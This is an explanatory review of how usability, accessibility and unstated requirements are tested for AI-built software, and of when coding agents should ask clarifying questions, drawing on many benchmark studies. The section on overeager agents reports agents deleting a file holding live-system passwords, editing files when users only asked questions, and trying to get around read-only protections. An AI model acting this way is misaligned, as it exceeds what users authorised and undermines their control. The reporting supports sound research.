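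The two faults matter more to some users than to others. An accounts clerk who pastes in all six values at once and knows the bank's fees may hardly notice either fault. Someone copying a long account number from a letter onto a phone might give up. The code is the same for both users, so no one can tell how usable the form is from the code alone.

A browser test could catch both faults. It could enter a bad account number and check that the other five fields keep their contents, then check that "4.00" appears before the confirm button becomes available. That second test would also pass if the fee were in pale grey text that nobody reads. Other methods examine different things:

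| Method | What it examines | Would it reveal the cleared fields? | Would it reveal the missing fee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser test | Whether chosen actions give expected results | Only if someone wrote a test for it | Only if someone wrote a test for it |
| Accessibility scanner | The page's code, for breaches of fixed rules | No | No |
| Expert review | The interface, against general design rules | Probably | Probably |
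| Simulated user | A language model's attempt at a task | Perhaps, if the model makes an error | Perhaps, if someone asks about surprises |
| Observed people | Their actions and reactions | Yes, if someone makes an error | Yes, if they see the charge |

### How many accessibility problems do scanners find?

Accessibility is how well people with the widest range of needs and abilities can use something. Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that reads a page aloud, but it can't describe an icon button without a text label. Scanners check for such faults by comparing a page's code with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which serve as a reference for accessibility law in the US and the EU.

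The UK's Government Digital Service built a page with 143 deliberate accessibility barriers and ran ten scanners on it (*What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage*, 2017). Individual scanners found between 17% and 41% of the barriers, and all ten together found 71%. They missed barriers such as links that differed from the surrounding text only in colour.

Deque's *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* gives a higher figure for a single scanner. Deque, which sells accessibility tools, examined first-time audits of more than 13,000 pages or page states. Its scanner found 57.38% of nearly 300,000 problems, and human auditors found the rest.

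The difference comes partly from what each study counted. Deque's scanner found breaches of only 16 of the 50 WCAG criteria, but these included the most common ones. Poor contrast between text and background made up 30% of all the problems, and the scanner found 83% of those, since software can calculate contrast from the two colours. Without the contrast problems, the share it found falls to 46%. It found only 234 of 9,412 problems with keyboard use. It found none of the 668 problems with how pages identified users' errors and none of the 15 with preventing errors in legal and financial transactions. These two criteria are the closest to the transfer form's faults.

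Scanners are also better at finding missing labels than wrong ones. *AccessGuru* (2025) notes that they miss violations that depend on meaning. For example, if a chart's text description is just "picture", a scanner may accept it even though a blind user would learn nothing about the chart from it.

### Websites that work but aren't accessible

In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026), Huq, Haider and colleagues had three coding agents build 90 websites with various models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Each site was a course catalogue, a meal planner or a travel journal. A program worked through each site's features, and three scanners checked the pages at several points, because some problems appear only after a click.

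Of the 90 sites, 80 passed every functional test, but all 90 had accessibility problems. The scanners flagged an average of 80 page elements per site, and every site had text with poor contrast. Accessibility came up in 39 of the 81 runs with available summaries of the agent's reasoning, but no agent ran an accessibility check.

The researchers then rebuilt 24 of the sites with each of two Skills. Skills are files of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. One Skill covered accessibility in general, and the other covered only contrast. The accessibility score in the table is the average of the share of page elements without a detected problem and the share of checkable WCAG criteria that the site didn't breach.

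| Average for 24 sites | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score (out of 100) | 88.1 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| Page elements with poor contrast | 12.5% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Functional tests passed | 97.4% | 78.4% | 94.3% |

Both Skills improved accessibility, but functional scores fell by 19 points with the general one. When the researchers repeated identical runs three times, functional scores differed by about 7 points on average, so chance could explain the small drop with the contrast Skill but probably not the larger drop with the general one.

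Some repairs also helped one group of users but made things harder for another. Agents gave buttons more descriptive hidden labels, which screen readers read aloud. But people who control a computer by voice say the words they see on the screen, and a button may not respond if its hidden label doesn't match them. On one site built without a Skill, a button displayed "EpochHistory, in context" but had the hidden label "Go to course catalog".

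Three blind testers also tried six of the sites. They reported 10, 7 and 5 problems on a meal planner where the scanners had flagged 15 elements, but only 2, 2 and 3 on a travel journal with 25 flagged elements. Three testers are too few to estimate how often such mismatches occur, but the number of flagged elements was a poor guide to how many problems these testers reported. With the general Skill, testers reported fewer problems in five of nine comparisons, the same number in three and more in one.

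### Reviewing an interface against design rules

Usability experts often review an interface against heuristics, short general rules of good design. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (Gao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2026) adapts eight rules by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. One is that "erroneous actions should leave the interface state unchanged", which the transfer form breaks when it clears the fields. Another is that users should feel in control and get no unpleasant surprises, such as an undisclosed fee. A reviewer could find both faults in minutes without watching customers use the form.

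To create examples of bad design, Gao and colleagues had a coding agent build imitations of popular websites and then alter many of them to break one of the rules. Three of the researchers inspected 47 sites without knowing which the agent had altered. In 75% of cases, all three agreed that the altered version was less usable than the original.

People agreed much less when neither site had a planted fault. Seventeen people with design training or experience each chose the more usable site in 30 pairs. On pairs that several people judged, their agreement was 0.308, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same model had built both sites in a pair from the same instructions, so the two may have been about equally usable. Participants also spent only about 55 seconds on each pair, and they gave preferences rather than completing set tasks.

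Language models can do such reviews too. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), a model found 73% and 77% of the usability problems in two apps, while five experts together found 57% and 63%. But when Gao and colleagues asked five models to use websites and score them, the models told altered sites from the originals little better than chance, or worse. Those models are now well behind the best. Training one of them on pairs of sites improved its judgements, so the weakness is at least partly fixable. Listing plausible faults may also be easier than judging how much they matter. *UXBench* (2026) tests the usefulness of a model's review more directly, by giving the review to a repair agent and measuring whether the interface improves.

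### Simulated users who don't get lost

A language model can also act as a user. In Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh's *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025), ten people and two models, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked through tasks in a language-learning app and a travel-booking app, explaining each choice as they went. The researchers counted a possible failure point wherever an explanation expressed confusion or uncertainty.

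| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Average steps per completed task | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |

The people revealed ten possible failure points, while all 16 model runs together revealed three. In one task, a participant looking for a lesson on food and drink couldn't decide between two menus that both seemed right. A model considered the same menus and picked the likelier one without noting that the choice was confusing. People also misremembered where they had seen a feature, whereas the models were given a full record of the earlier screens. On the transfer form, a model would have no trouble retyping six fields from memory.

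The models did better when the researchers asked them to rate how confusing each screen was. If GPT-4 flagged a screen, the odds that a person had trouble there were about five to eight times higher. The ratings were much less informative when the model saw single screens without working through the app. Newer models may notice more, but they are also less likely to get lost, so they will probably still need to be asked explicitly where people might struggle. Simulated users can also be too lenient. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people and found that the simulated users were more cooperative and often gave higher ratings.

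### Trying out whole applications

Some faults are hard to find because they don't show in the interface. In January 2026, DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, described building more than 15 applications with five coding tools, including Claude, Cursor and Replit. The lab recorded hundreds of failures and sorted them into nine patterns, such as misplaced page elements, wrong business rules and hidden errors.

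In a journal app, the user clicked a button to summarise an entry and the request failed. The code recorded the error in the developer console, which most users never open, and left "Generating…" on the screen indefinitely. Another version had a placeholder instead of the key it needed to reach the summarising service. When the request failed, the app displayed a prewritten summary beginning "Today was a good day". A test that checked only whether a summary appeared would pass, and a user who had had a good day might believe the summary was real. DAPLab doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, so its findings are more useful as a checklist than as a measure of frequency.

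Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Position* that unit tests can be a poor fit for users without programming experience, who need evidence they can inspect, such as a preview. These users can also react to a preview as they would to an analyst's prototype.

*Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates that process with 50 web projects. Each begins with a short request, such as a shopping website with a product list, a cart and user accounts. After an agent builds the site, a model operates it in a browser and checks it against a hidden list of expected behaviours. A second model turns the failures into feedback, and the agent revises the site. The table shows the share of checks passed, weighted by difficulty, for four models running in Claude Code. The last column is for agents that got the full requirements at the start but only one attempt.

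| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Full requirements, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.7% | 82.4% | 89.4% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 80.3% | 88.1% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5 | 40.8% | 66.5% | 76.6% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 41.3% | 60.4% | 70.1% | 54.8% |

Feedback made a large difference, but the last column doesn't show that feedback works better than a full description, because the agents given a full description had no chance to fix their mistakes. After three rounds, the best combination of model and agent passed every check on only 52% of the projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed them all after eight rounds.

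Real users would probably give less thorough feedback than the simulated user, which has an average of 16 prepared checks per project and reports the failures it finds. A person might try three things and overlook the rest. Human annotators agreed with the browser model on 93% of individual verdicts, but they were judging only whether a site met the requirements in the prepared checks. A site that cleared its forms after every error could pass unless one of the checks covered that problem.

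### Users with different skills and permissions

ISO's definition of users includes people who operate a system, maintain it, or use its output. The person who receives an agent's work may therefore have their own usability needs. In *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user with a particular role asks for a programming task and adds requirements that suit the role. A student wants explanations, a shop owner can't install software, and an analyst lacks permission to create database indexes. The agent must complete the task and meet every added requirement.

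On 100 tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 48%. The smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 19%, or 45% when the researchers removed the roles and their requirements. The difference between Luna's two scores is probably inflated, because the researchers used Luna to look for tasks that it could solve normally but failed once they added a role. Luna still scored only 20% when it was given all the requirements at the start, so learning them late wasn't the main difficulty.

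GPT-6 Luna met the added requirements much more often for some roles than for others:

| Simulated user | Sessions in which the agent met the added requirements |
|---|---|
| Founder dealing with a leaked password | 4 of 4 |
| Lead programmer focused on tests | 4 of 4 |
| Analyst with limited permissions | 5 of 6 |
| First-time contributor to a project | 7 of 14 |
| Student | 6 of 13 |
| Manager | 4 of 15 |
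| Shop owner | 1 of 4 |

The groups are small and had different tasks, so the table is only suggestive. The individual failures are more informative. One manager needed to know what to do in each scenario and what should then appear on the screen, but the agent reported only that its checks had passed. The agent also had to give one shop owner a way to undo a change, but by the time it finished, the change itself was gone.

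A language model simulated the users and judged the results, and Wang, Hou and colleagues acknowledge that human satisfaction needs separate validation. The benchmark measures whether agents meet requirements that a simulated user stated, but real shop owners might care about something else.

### Can design rules replace watching people?

The best argument for relying on established patterns is that much of what makes software usable is already well known. A design is easier to learn when it follows the habits people bring from other apps. When Zhong and colleagues asked where to change the currency in the booking app, a participant and a model both correctly chose the profile page, because apps usually keep such settings there. Gao's researchers mostly agreed about sites with planted faults, and the contrast Skill removed about two-thirds of the contrast problems without anyone consulting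 a user. An agent can apply rules like these after every edit, which would be impractical with human testers.

One reason to watch people use a feature is that rules don't show which problems will trouble a particular group. The scanner counts didn't match the blind testers' experience. The more descriptive labels could help screen-reader users but hinder people who use voice control. Designers often disagreed about which of two sites was more usable when neither had an obvious fault. Participants in Zhong's study got lost where the models flagged no difficulty, sometimes because of a false memory that no one could have predicted by inspecting the screen.

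Watching a few people doesn't find everything either. The three blind testers reported different numbers of problems on the same meal planner, and eight of Zhong's ten participants were between 18 and 23. Sessions also take time, about 55 minutes each in that study, so it makes sense to first fix the faults that rules can catch. A reviewer can require the transfer form to show its fee above the confirm button, and a browser test can check that it stays there. Someone still has to watch customers use the form to find out whether they notice the fee before pressing the button.

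## Can agents work out unstated requirements from the project itself?

A coding agent can often find requirements that the user left out by reading the project's code and documentation, looking through records of past runs, and running the software to see what happens. To do this, it has to treat the request as evidence of what the user wants rather than as a complete description.

### A retry that charges twice

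The idea is older than coding agents. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied it to reward functions, the formulas used to score how good each outcome of a robot's actions is. In the paper's example, Alice expects a robot to cross grass and dirt, so she writes a formula that rewards reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She never thought of lava, so the formula leaves it out, and a robot that follows the formula literally may drive through lava.

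A more careful robot would consider the setting Alice had in mind. With no lava around, she would have written the same formula whether she minded lava or not, so the formula gives no information about lava. The robot can then avoid it or ask. In simplified notation, the assumption behind this reasoning is:

P(f | g, S) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here f is the formula the designer wrote, g is the true goal, S is the setting the designer expected, and V is how well a robot following f in S would serve g. β is larger when the designer is better at writing formulas. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal, given the formula.

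Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, take a similar view of requests to coding agents. In their main example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The user assumes that timed-out payments have failed, but according to the request logs, the payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost. The unstated requirement is to charge each order exactly once.

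| What the program does after a timeout | If the payment failed | If the payment went through |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays again | One charge | Two charges |
| Pays again only if there was no charge | One charge | One charge |

Both programs do the same thing in the situation the user imagined, so the user had no reason to mention double charges. A test that simulates a failed payment can't distinguish the programs either, but an agent can by reading the logs.

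### What users leave out of real requests

Liu and colleagues had people read 100 sessions from the SWE-chat dataset, which averaged 17 user messages each. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out something that later turned out to be necessary. The readers judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

Liu and colleagues describe these as requirements that an agent could have inferred from the project, but the readers applied a broader standard. They counted anything that could be inferred from the session up to that point, including errors already in the agent's work, so an agent couldn't necessarily have known all of it at the start. The readers also knew what the user went on to request, which can make a requirement look more obvious than it was. Even by this generous standard, nearly half of the later requirements had to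 come from the user.

### A benchmark with the answers in the project

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, TiGanEval, has 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks, such as machine learning experiments. Each task has five requirements that a program can check. The user's first message covers at most two of them, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none. The agent can find the rest in the project, whereas in another benchmark, HiL-Bench, only the user can supply the missing information.

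In one task, a user called Marek wants a nightly check for services whose settings no longer match the declared ones. He explains that the order of the settings doesn't matter. He doesn't say that a problem lasting several nights should stay on a single record, but the project's recorded runs show this.

The models worked under three conditions:

- **Full.** The first message stated all five requirements.
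- **Partial.** The agent got the short message. Its instructions said to treat the user's messages as evidence and to investigate the project.
- **Literal.** The agent got the short message and orders to do only what it explicitly asked, without inferring anything more.

Agents with the short message could submit their work up to four times. After a failed submission, a simulated user described one visible consequence, such as a customer charged twice. An agent therefore heard about at most three problems before its last submission. If its first submission missed more than three requirements, it had to work out at least one without being told.

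The table shows the percentage of tasks in which eight leading models met all five requirements:

| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, by fourth submission | Full, one submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
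| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

On the first submission, the short message lowered the models' success rates by 53 to 67 percentage points. Agents told to treat the message as evidence met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the individual requirements than agents told to take it literally. That comparison doesn't show how much the first instruction would help an ordinary agent, because few people forbid their agents to infer anything.

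Unstated requirements were harder to work out on research tasks. On software tasks, the models' first submissions with the short message met 56% to 81% as many requirements as with the full message. On research tasks, they met only 30% to 66% as many. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can often expose a software fault by running the program, but a badly chosen control group or measurement range doesn't cause an error, so the agent has to notice it while reading the records.

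### Evidence that agents saw but didn't use

Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts under the partial condition and assigned each one a main cause:

| What went wrong | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent followed its own rule instead of the one in the project | 25 |
| The agent's own run of the software showed the fault, but it never fixed it | 21 |
| It fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
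| It followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| It never ran the experiment that would have settled the question | 5 |
| It broke a requirement that it had already met | 4 |
| It got stuck, for example by repeating the same action | 24 |

The first five causes, which account for 72 attempts, all involve mishandling available evidence. The sample includes four small models that mostly got stuck, so mishandled evidence probably makes up a larger share of the leading models' failures.

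Complaints from the simulated user helped, but the leading models fixed only 37% to 59% of the reported problems by the next submission. One difficulty is that a complaint describes a single consequence, and the agent has to infer the general rule. In one task, the user reports that a network connection stayed open after a response ended. The program must close the connection when the response finishes, when it fails, and when the caller stops reading partway through. Agents often fixed only the reported case and then wrote a test for that case, which passed.

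Marek's task shows how it helps to look for the project's own rule. GPT-5.6-Luna's first submission met one of the five requirements. When Marek complained about duplicate records, Luna consulted the recorded runs and adopted the project's way of identifying a record. This removed the duplicates and also corrected how problems were closed, which Marek hadn't mentioned. Luna met all five requirements on its fourth submission. GPT-5.6-Sol's first submission met two requirements, but Sol didn't fully fix the duplicates after two complaints about them, and it twice resubmitted its work unchanged.

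Making agents plan first didn't help. In a plan mode tested on three models, the agent could investigate but not edit until it had written a plan. Success on the first submission stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna but fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi-K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan. A plan mode that required them to check more of the records might work better.

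### Are the inferred requirements what users want?

The 53-to-67-point loss is so large partly because a task counts as a success only if all five requirements hold. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each requirement will meet all five 59% of the time. If that chance drops to 60%, it will meet all five 8% of the time, so a 30-point loss per requirement becomes a 51-point loss in the success rate. The models' actual loss per requirement was 23 to 43 points, which is still large.

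The way Liu and colleagues built the tasks also affects the result. Claude Opus 5 wrote the first versions, and human experts reviewed and repaired them. The builders removed explicit statements of the missing rules from the project's files and left only indirect evidence, whereas a real project might explain its rules in a comment. But real projects often contain no evidence of what the user wants. The builders also checked that agents did worse with the short message, so the size of the gap results partly from the design. None of the eight models tested is a Claude or GPT-6 model.

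A more basic objection is that a requirement an agent can discover may not be what the user wants. Liu and colleagues tried to include only requirements that any reasonable owner would need. Charging each order once clearly qualifies. In Marek's task, a problem that disappears and later returns must get a new record. His request for a list of "newly detected" items partly supports this, but another owner might prefer to reopen the old record. Past runs show how the project has behaved, but a user may be asking for a change because they dislike that behaviour.

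### Do failures begin before the coding?

Missed requirements were the most common obstacle in the SWE-RPG benchmark, and Zhou and colleagues also compared them with failures at later stages. An LLM judge read each unsuccessful run and recorded the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong. Across the 18 combinations of agent and model, the ranges were:

| Where the run first went wrong | Share of all runs |
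|---|---|
| Clarifying the requirements | 24.5% to 46.0% |
| Planning the change | 5.5% to 17.8% |
| Writing the code | 7.4% to 37.4% |

The judge agreed with people on 46 of 50 runs. But recording only the earliest mistake in each run biases the results toward the first stage. An agent that missed a requirement might have written faulty code anyway, so correcting the misunderstanding wouldn't necessarily make the run succeed.

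The software around the model also affects where runs go wrong. Codex and Claude Code each resolved about 40% of the tasks when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Requirements were the first problem in 26.4% of Codex's runs and 40.5% of Claude Code's, while coding was the first problem in 23.9% of Codex's runs and 7.4% of Claude Code's.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much of the reference plan each agent's log covered. OpenCode resolved slightly more tasks than the other two agents, even though its logs covered the least. An agent may understand more than it writes down, so its understanding is hard to judge from its log.

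### Collecting a project's rules in advance

If agents overlook evidence while working on a task, another program could collect it beforehand. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches a project for norms, the rules and habits contributors should follow. It lists each norm with the supporting evidence and the files it applies to, so that a coding agent can consult the list.

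They tested three small, inexpensive models on 121 tasks. In one, a model added an option to Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates. Its code passed all 171 functional checks, but the model didn't add a changelog entry, which Jinja's guide for contributors requires. The models met 43% to 52% of the norms that the task description didn't mention, and 50% to 61% when they had the prepared list.

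Unwritten norms are harder to extract. Several Jinja functions return a special "undefined" value when given an empty list, but the sum function returns zero. A program that missed this exception might conclude that every function that reduces a list to one value should return "undefined", and an agent that applied that rule to sum would break it. The program by He and colleagues looks for such counterexamples and narrows the rule, in this case to functions that pick one item from a list. About 86% of the norms in a sample were correct, so an agent that trusted all the program's norms would follow some false ones.

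### When an agent infers too much

An agent can also infer permission to do things the user never wanted. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, but three of the agents deleted a third, old-looking file that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system.

In a set of similar scenarios, Claude Code never exceeded the request when the instructions stated what it was allowed to do. When Qu and colleagues removed that statement, it exceeded the request in 17.1% of cases. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate varied with the surrounding software, from 1.1% in an agent that asks before continuing to 27.7% in one that doesn't. Each scenario contained a deliberate temptation, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

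Lim and Neo (2026) used more natural situations in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a language model continue as the user, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked why Kimi had chosen a certain way of handling failures and whether it would create a duplicate task. Kimi agreed that both were problems and edited three files.

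Some of these edits changed only comments or documentation, and some users would have welcomed the fix, since a question like "Wouldn't that create a duplicate?" can be a polite request for one. But Tang and colleagues found that real developers complained when agents treated a question as permission to edit. In 39% of the episodes where agents went beyond the request, they also misread what the developer wanted. The share of complaints about overreach fell between February 2025 and April 2026.

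Agents also ignored evidence that they should not change a file. In another of Lim and Neo's experiments, the file an agent needed to edit was read-only, possibly on purpose, but the models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. When a project file explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents asked to manage particular files modified unrelated ones in up to 21.5% of cases.

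Models that are better at finding missing requirements may also be more likely to make changes the user didn't ask for. Kimi K3 did much better than GPT-5.6 Terra on TiGanEval's short messages, but it also edited files about five times as often when the user had only asked questions. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and Terra was the worst of the three at respecting read-only files.

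Unstated requirements of a task are different from extra work the user might also want. An agent that adds a payment retry should check for an earlier charge, because otherwise the retry will charge some customers twice. The project's logs may also show customers the shop has already charged twice. The user would probably want to refund them, but a request for a retry doesn't authorise the agent to issue refunds.

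## When is a clarifying question worth its cost?

The agent that finds the double charges could ask the shop's owner whether to refund them. A question like this can prevent hours of wasted work, but it also interrupts someone who may have handed over the job so they could do something else.

### A rule for deciding

Suppose the agent's best reading of a request is right with probability p. If the reading is wrong, finding and fixing the mistake costs L minutes. Answering a question costs the user c minutes, and the answer settles the matter. Proceeding without asking then has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so asking pays when:

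(1 − p)L > c

| Chance that the reading is right | Cost of a wrong build | Expected cost of proceeding | Cost of asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 minutes | 12 minutes | 5 minutes | Ask |
| 95% | 60 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | Proceed |
| 95% | 600 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | Ask |

Asking and proceeding without asking have the same expected loss when p = 1 − c/L, where p is the agent's probability of being right, c is the loss from asking, and L is the loss from a mistake. If a question takes five minutes and a mistake would waste an hour, the agent should ask when it is less than about 92% sure. If a mistake would waste ten hours, it should ask unless it is more than 99% sure. So the same small doubt can justify a question about a payment but not about the wording of a button.

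The agent can also look for the answer first. Suppose a search costs s and settles the matter with probability q. If the search fails, the agent asks, so the expected cost is s + (1 − q)c. That is less than c when:

s < qc

If asking a question would take five minutes and a search has an even chance of finding the answer, it is worth searching for up to 2.5 minutes first. Even odds are a reasonable starting guess, given Liu and colleagues' estimate that agents could have inferred about half of the useful requirements that users added later. Agents will find fewer than they could have inferred, which lowers the limit, but a minute of an agent's time is usually worth much less than a minute of the user's, which raises it.

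Searching for the answer can be worthwhile even when asking the user isn't. At p = 0.95 and L = 60, proceeding without the answer loses an expected 3 minutes, so a search with an even chance of finding it is worth up to 1.5 minutes.

Searching also turns up questions that the agent wouldn't otherwise have thought of. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, had people plant three to five gaps in each task, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions resolved 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Contradictions were the easiest gaps to spot from the description alone, because it often contained both conflicting statements.

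### Where the rule breaks down

The agent has to estimate p, and its estimate may be poor. Haing and colleagues' experiment showed that getting the same result from several runs is weak evidence that a reading is right. In the hour-long example, overconfidence wastes more time than underconfidence. If the agent is 95% confident but right only 80% of the time, it skips a five-minute question that would have saved an expected 12 minutes, for a net loss of 7 minutes. If it is 80% confident but right 95% of the time, it spends 5 minutes on a question that saves an expected 3, for a net loss of 2 minutes.

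The user may not know the answer either. If a reply settles the matter with probability r and otherwise changes nothing, asking is worthwhile only when r(1 − p)L > c. At p = 0.8 and L = 60, if the user knows the answer half the time, the expected saving falls from 12 minutes to 6, barely more than c. A confident but wrong reply can also do harm. The shop owner who asked for a payment retry believed that timed-out payments had failed, and would probably have said so if asked. The agent would do better to check that in the logs, then ask what should happen when a timed-out payment has gone through. The owner can answer that without knowing anything about the logs.

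Trinh and colleagues note that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. But an agent that judges each question separately can ask too few as well as too many. Suppose a request leaves five independent points open, the agent is 95% sure of each, and each wrong guess would waste an hour. Guessing on one point wastes three minutes on average, so no single point justifies a five-minute question. Guessing on all five wastes 15 minutes on average, so the agent should ask if the user can answer them all in one ten-minute reply. It shouldn't ask them in five separate interruptions, which would take 25 minutes.

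### When an answer is most useful

The rule treats L as fixed, but a misunderstanding usually does more damage the longer the agent works under it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. It used 84 tasks with some information removed, drawn from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (online tool use), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repair).

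In the main experiment, the researchers sent the agent the missing information in a message written as if the user had just remembered it. The agent couldn't ask questions. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the same model normally needed when it had the full request. In other runs, the agent had the full request from the start or never got the missing information. Each model had three attempts at each task, and the table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded.

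| Task and missing information | Never sent | Sent at 10% | Sent at 50% | Sent at 90% | Full request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools: what to deliver | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Online tools: which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair: what to deliver | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair: which data to use | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Code repair: a rule or limit | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

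With online tools, an early message about the goal recovered nearly everything, but a late one was useless. Gulati and colleagues generalise from such results in their summary, warning that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Their own figures for code repair contradict this, since even the latest messages raised success by 12 to 25 percentage points.

The difference may come from how easily an agent can undo its work. Gulati and colleagues began with a model in which it can't. If C is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information, their model gives:

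value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

This limit is too pessimistic for most code, because an agent that learns of a mistake can rewrite the file. But some repair tasks normally took a single action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which makes late answers look better than they are. Each row also covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so noise could explain why agents given the data source at 10% outscored agents that had it from the start.

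In code repair tasks, agents that got answers late still wasted work. By 10% of the way through a task, agents had taken an average of 0.7 actions that they wouldn't have taken with the full request, and by 90% they had taken 10.4. Gulati and colleagues advise agents to confirm the goal within the first few actions and to ask about data during the first half of the task. Agents can still read files before asking, since reading doesn't commit them to anything.

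When agents could choose when to ask, they didn't ask that early. In 300 further sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with the first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are now about a year old. These sessions can't be used to measure how much the delay hurt performance, because agents rarely completed the office tasks even with the full request.

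### Agents that track their own uncertainty

An agent might ask clarifying questions at better moments if it had to rate its uncertainty as it worked. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prompt that makes the agent rate how unclear the request is before each action. A rating of 0 means the request has exactly one correct solution, and 1 means critical details are missing. At 0.5, the user probably has an unstated preference and the agent "would be guessing on their behalf". If the rating reaches a threshold, the agent must ask.

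By the rule above, an agent should ask once its chance of being wrong exceeds c/L, which is about 8% when a mistake wastes an hour and under 1% when it wastes ten. A single threshold for every request would therefore produce too many questions about trivial choices or too few about important ones. The ratings aren't probabilities, so somebody would have to work out from experience what a rating of 0.3 means.

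An agent may record a doubt without acting on it. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested an agent that turns written descriptions of engineering problems into designs and marks the details it has assumed. When the agent could ask questions, it corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions on tasks whose descriptions were complete. If each of those questions took five minutes, they would take 225 minutes in total, so the six corrections would need to save more than 37.5 minutes each to be worthwhile.

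The researchers then let the agent ask only about details it had marked as assumed. The needless questions stopped, but the agent got three fewer results right because it didn't ask about those details. Forcing it to settle every assumption that affects the design might help, but nobody has tested that on this system.

Coding agents also stay silent when they should ask. Edwards and Schuster's Ask-or-Assume method lets the model decide whether to ask. According to *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a competing method, the model often misses necessary questions. CONTRA instead collects many possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change what the program does. That filter makes sense under the rule, because a wrong reading does no harm if every answer leads to the same program.

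### Alternatives to asking

An agent can also build what it thinks the user most likely meant and state its assumptions in a note. Suppose the user spends half a minute reading the note and catches any wrong guess early enough to fix it in 10 minutes instead of 60. At p = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.5 minutes, half the loss from asking. This depends on the user reading the note and understanding its consequences. "Each share is rounded to the nearest cent" sounds harmless, but a user would probably reply to "the shares may not add up to the bill." The note also can't replace a question if the program will charge customers before anyone reads the note.

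A quick prototype works better than a question when users don't know what they want until they see it. The developer who asked "could we paginate?" might have rejected infinite scroll after trying a rough version for a few seconds. But people react only to what a prototype shows them, so a demonstration in which every payment succeeds won't reveal a double charge.

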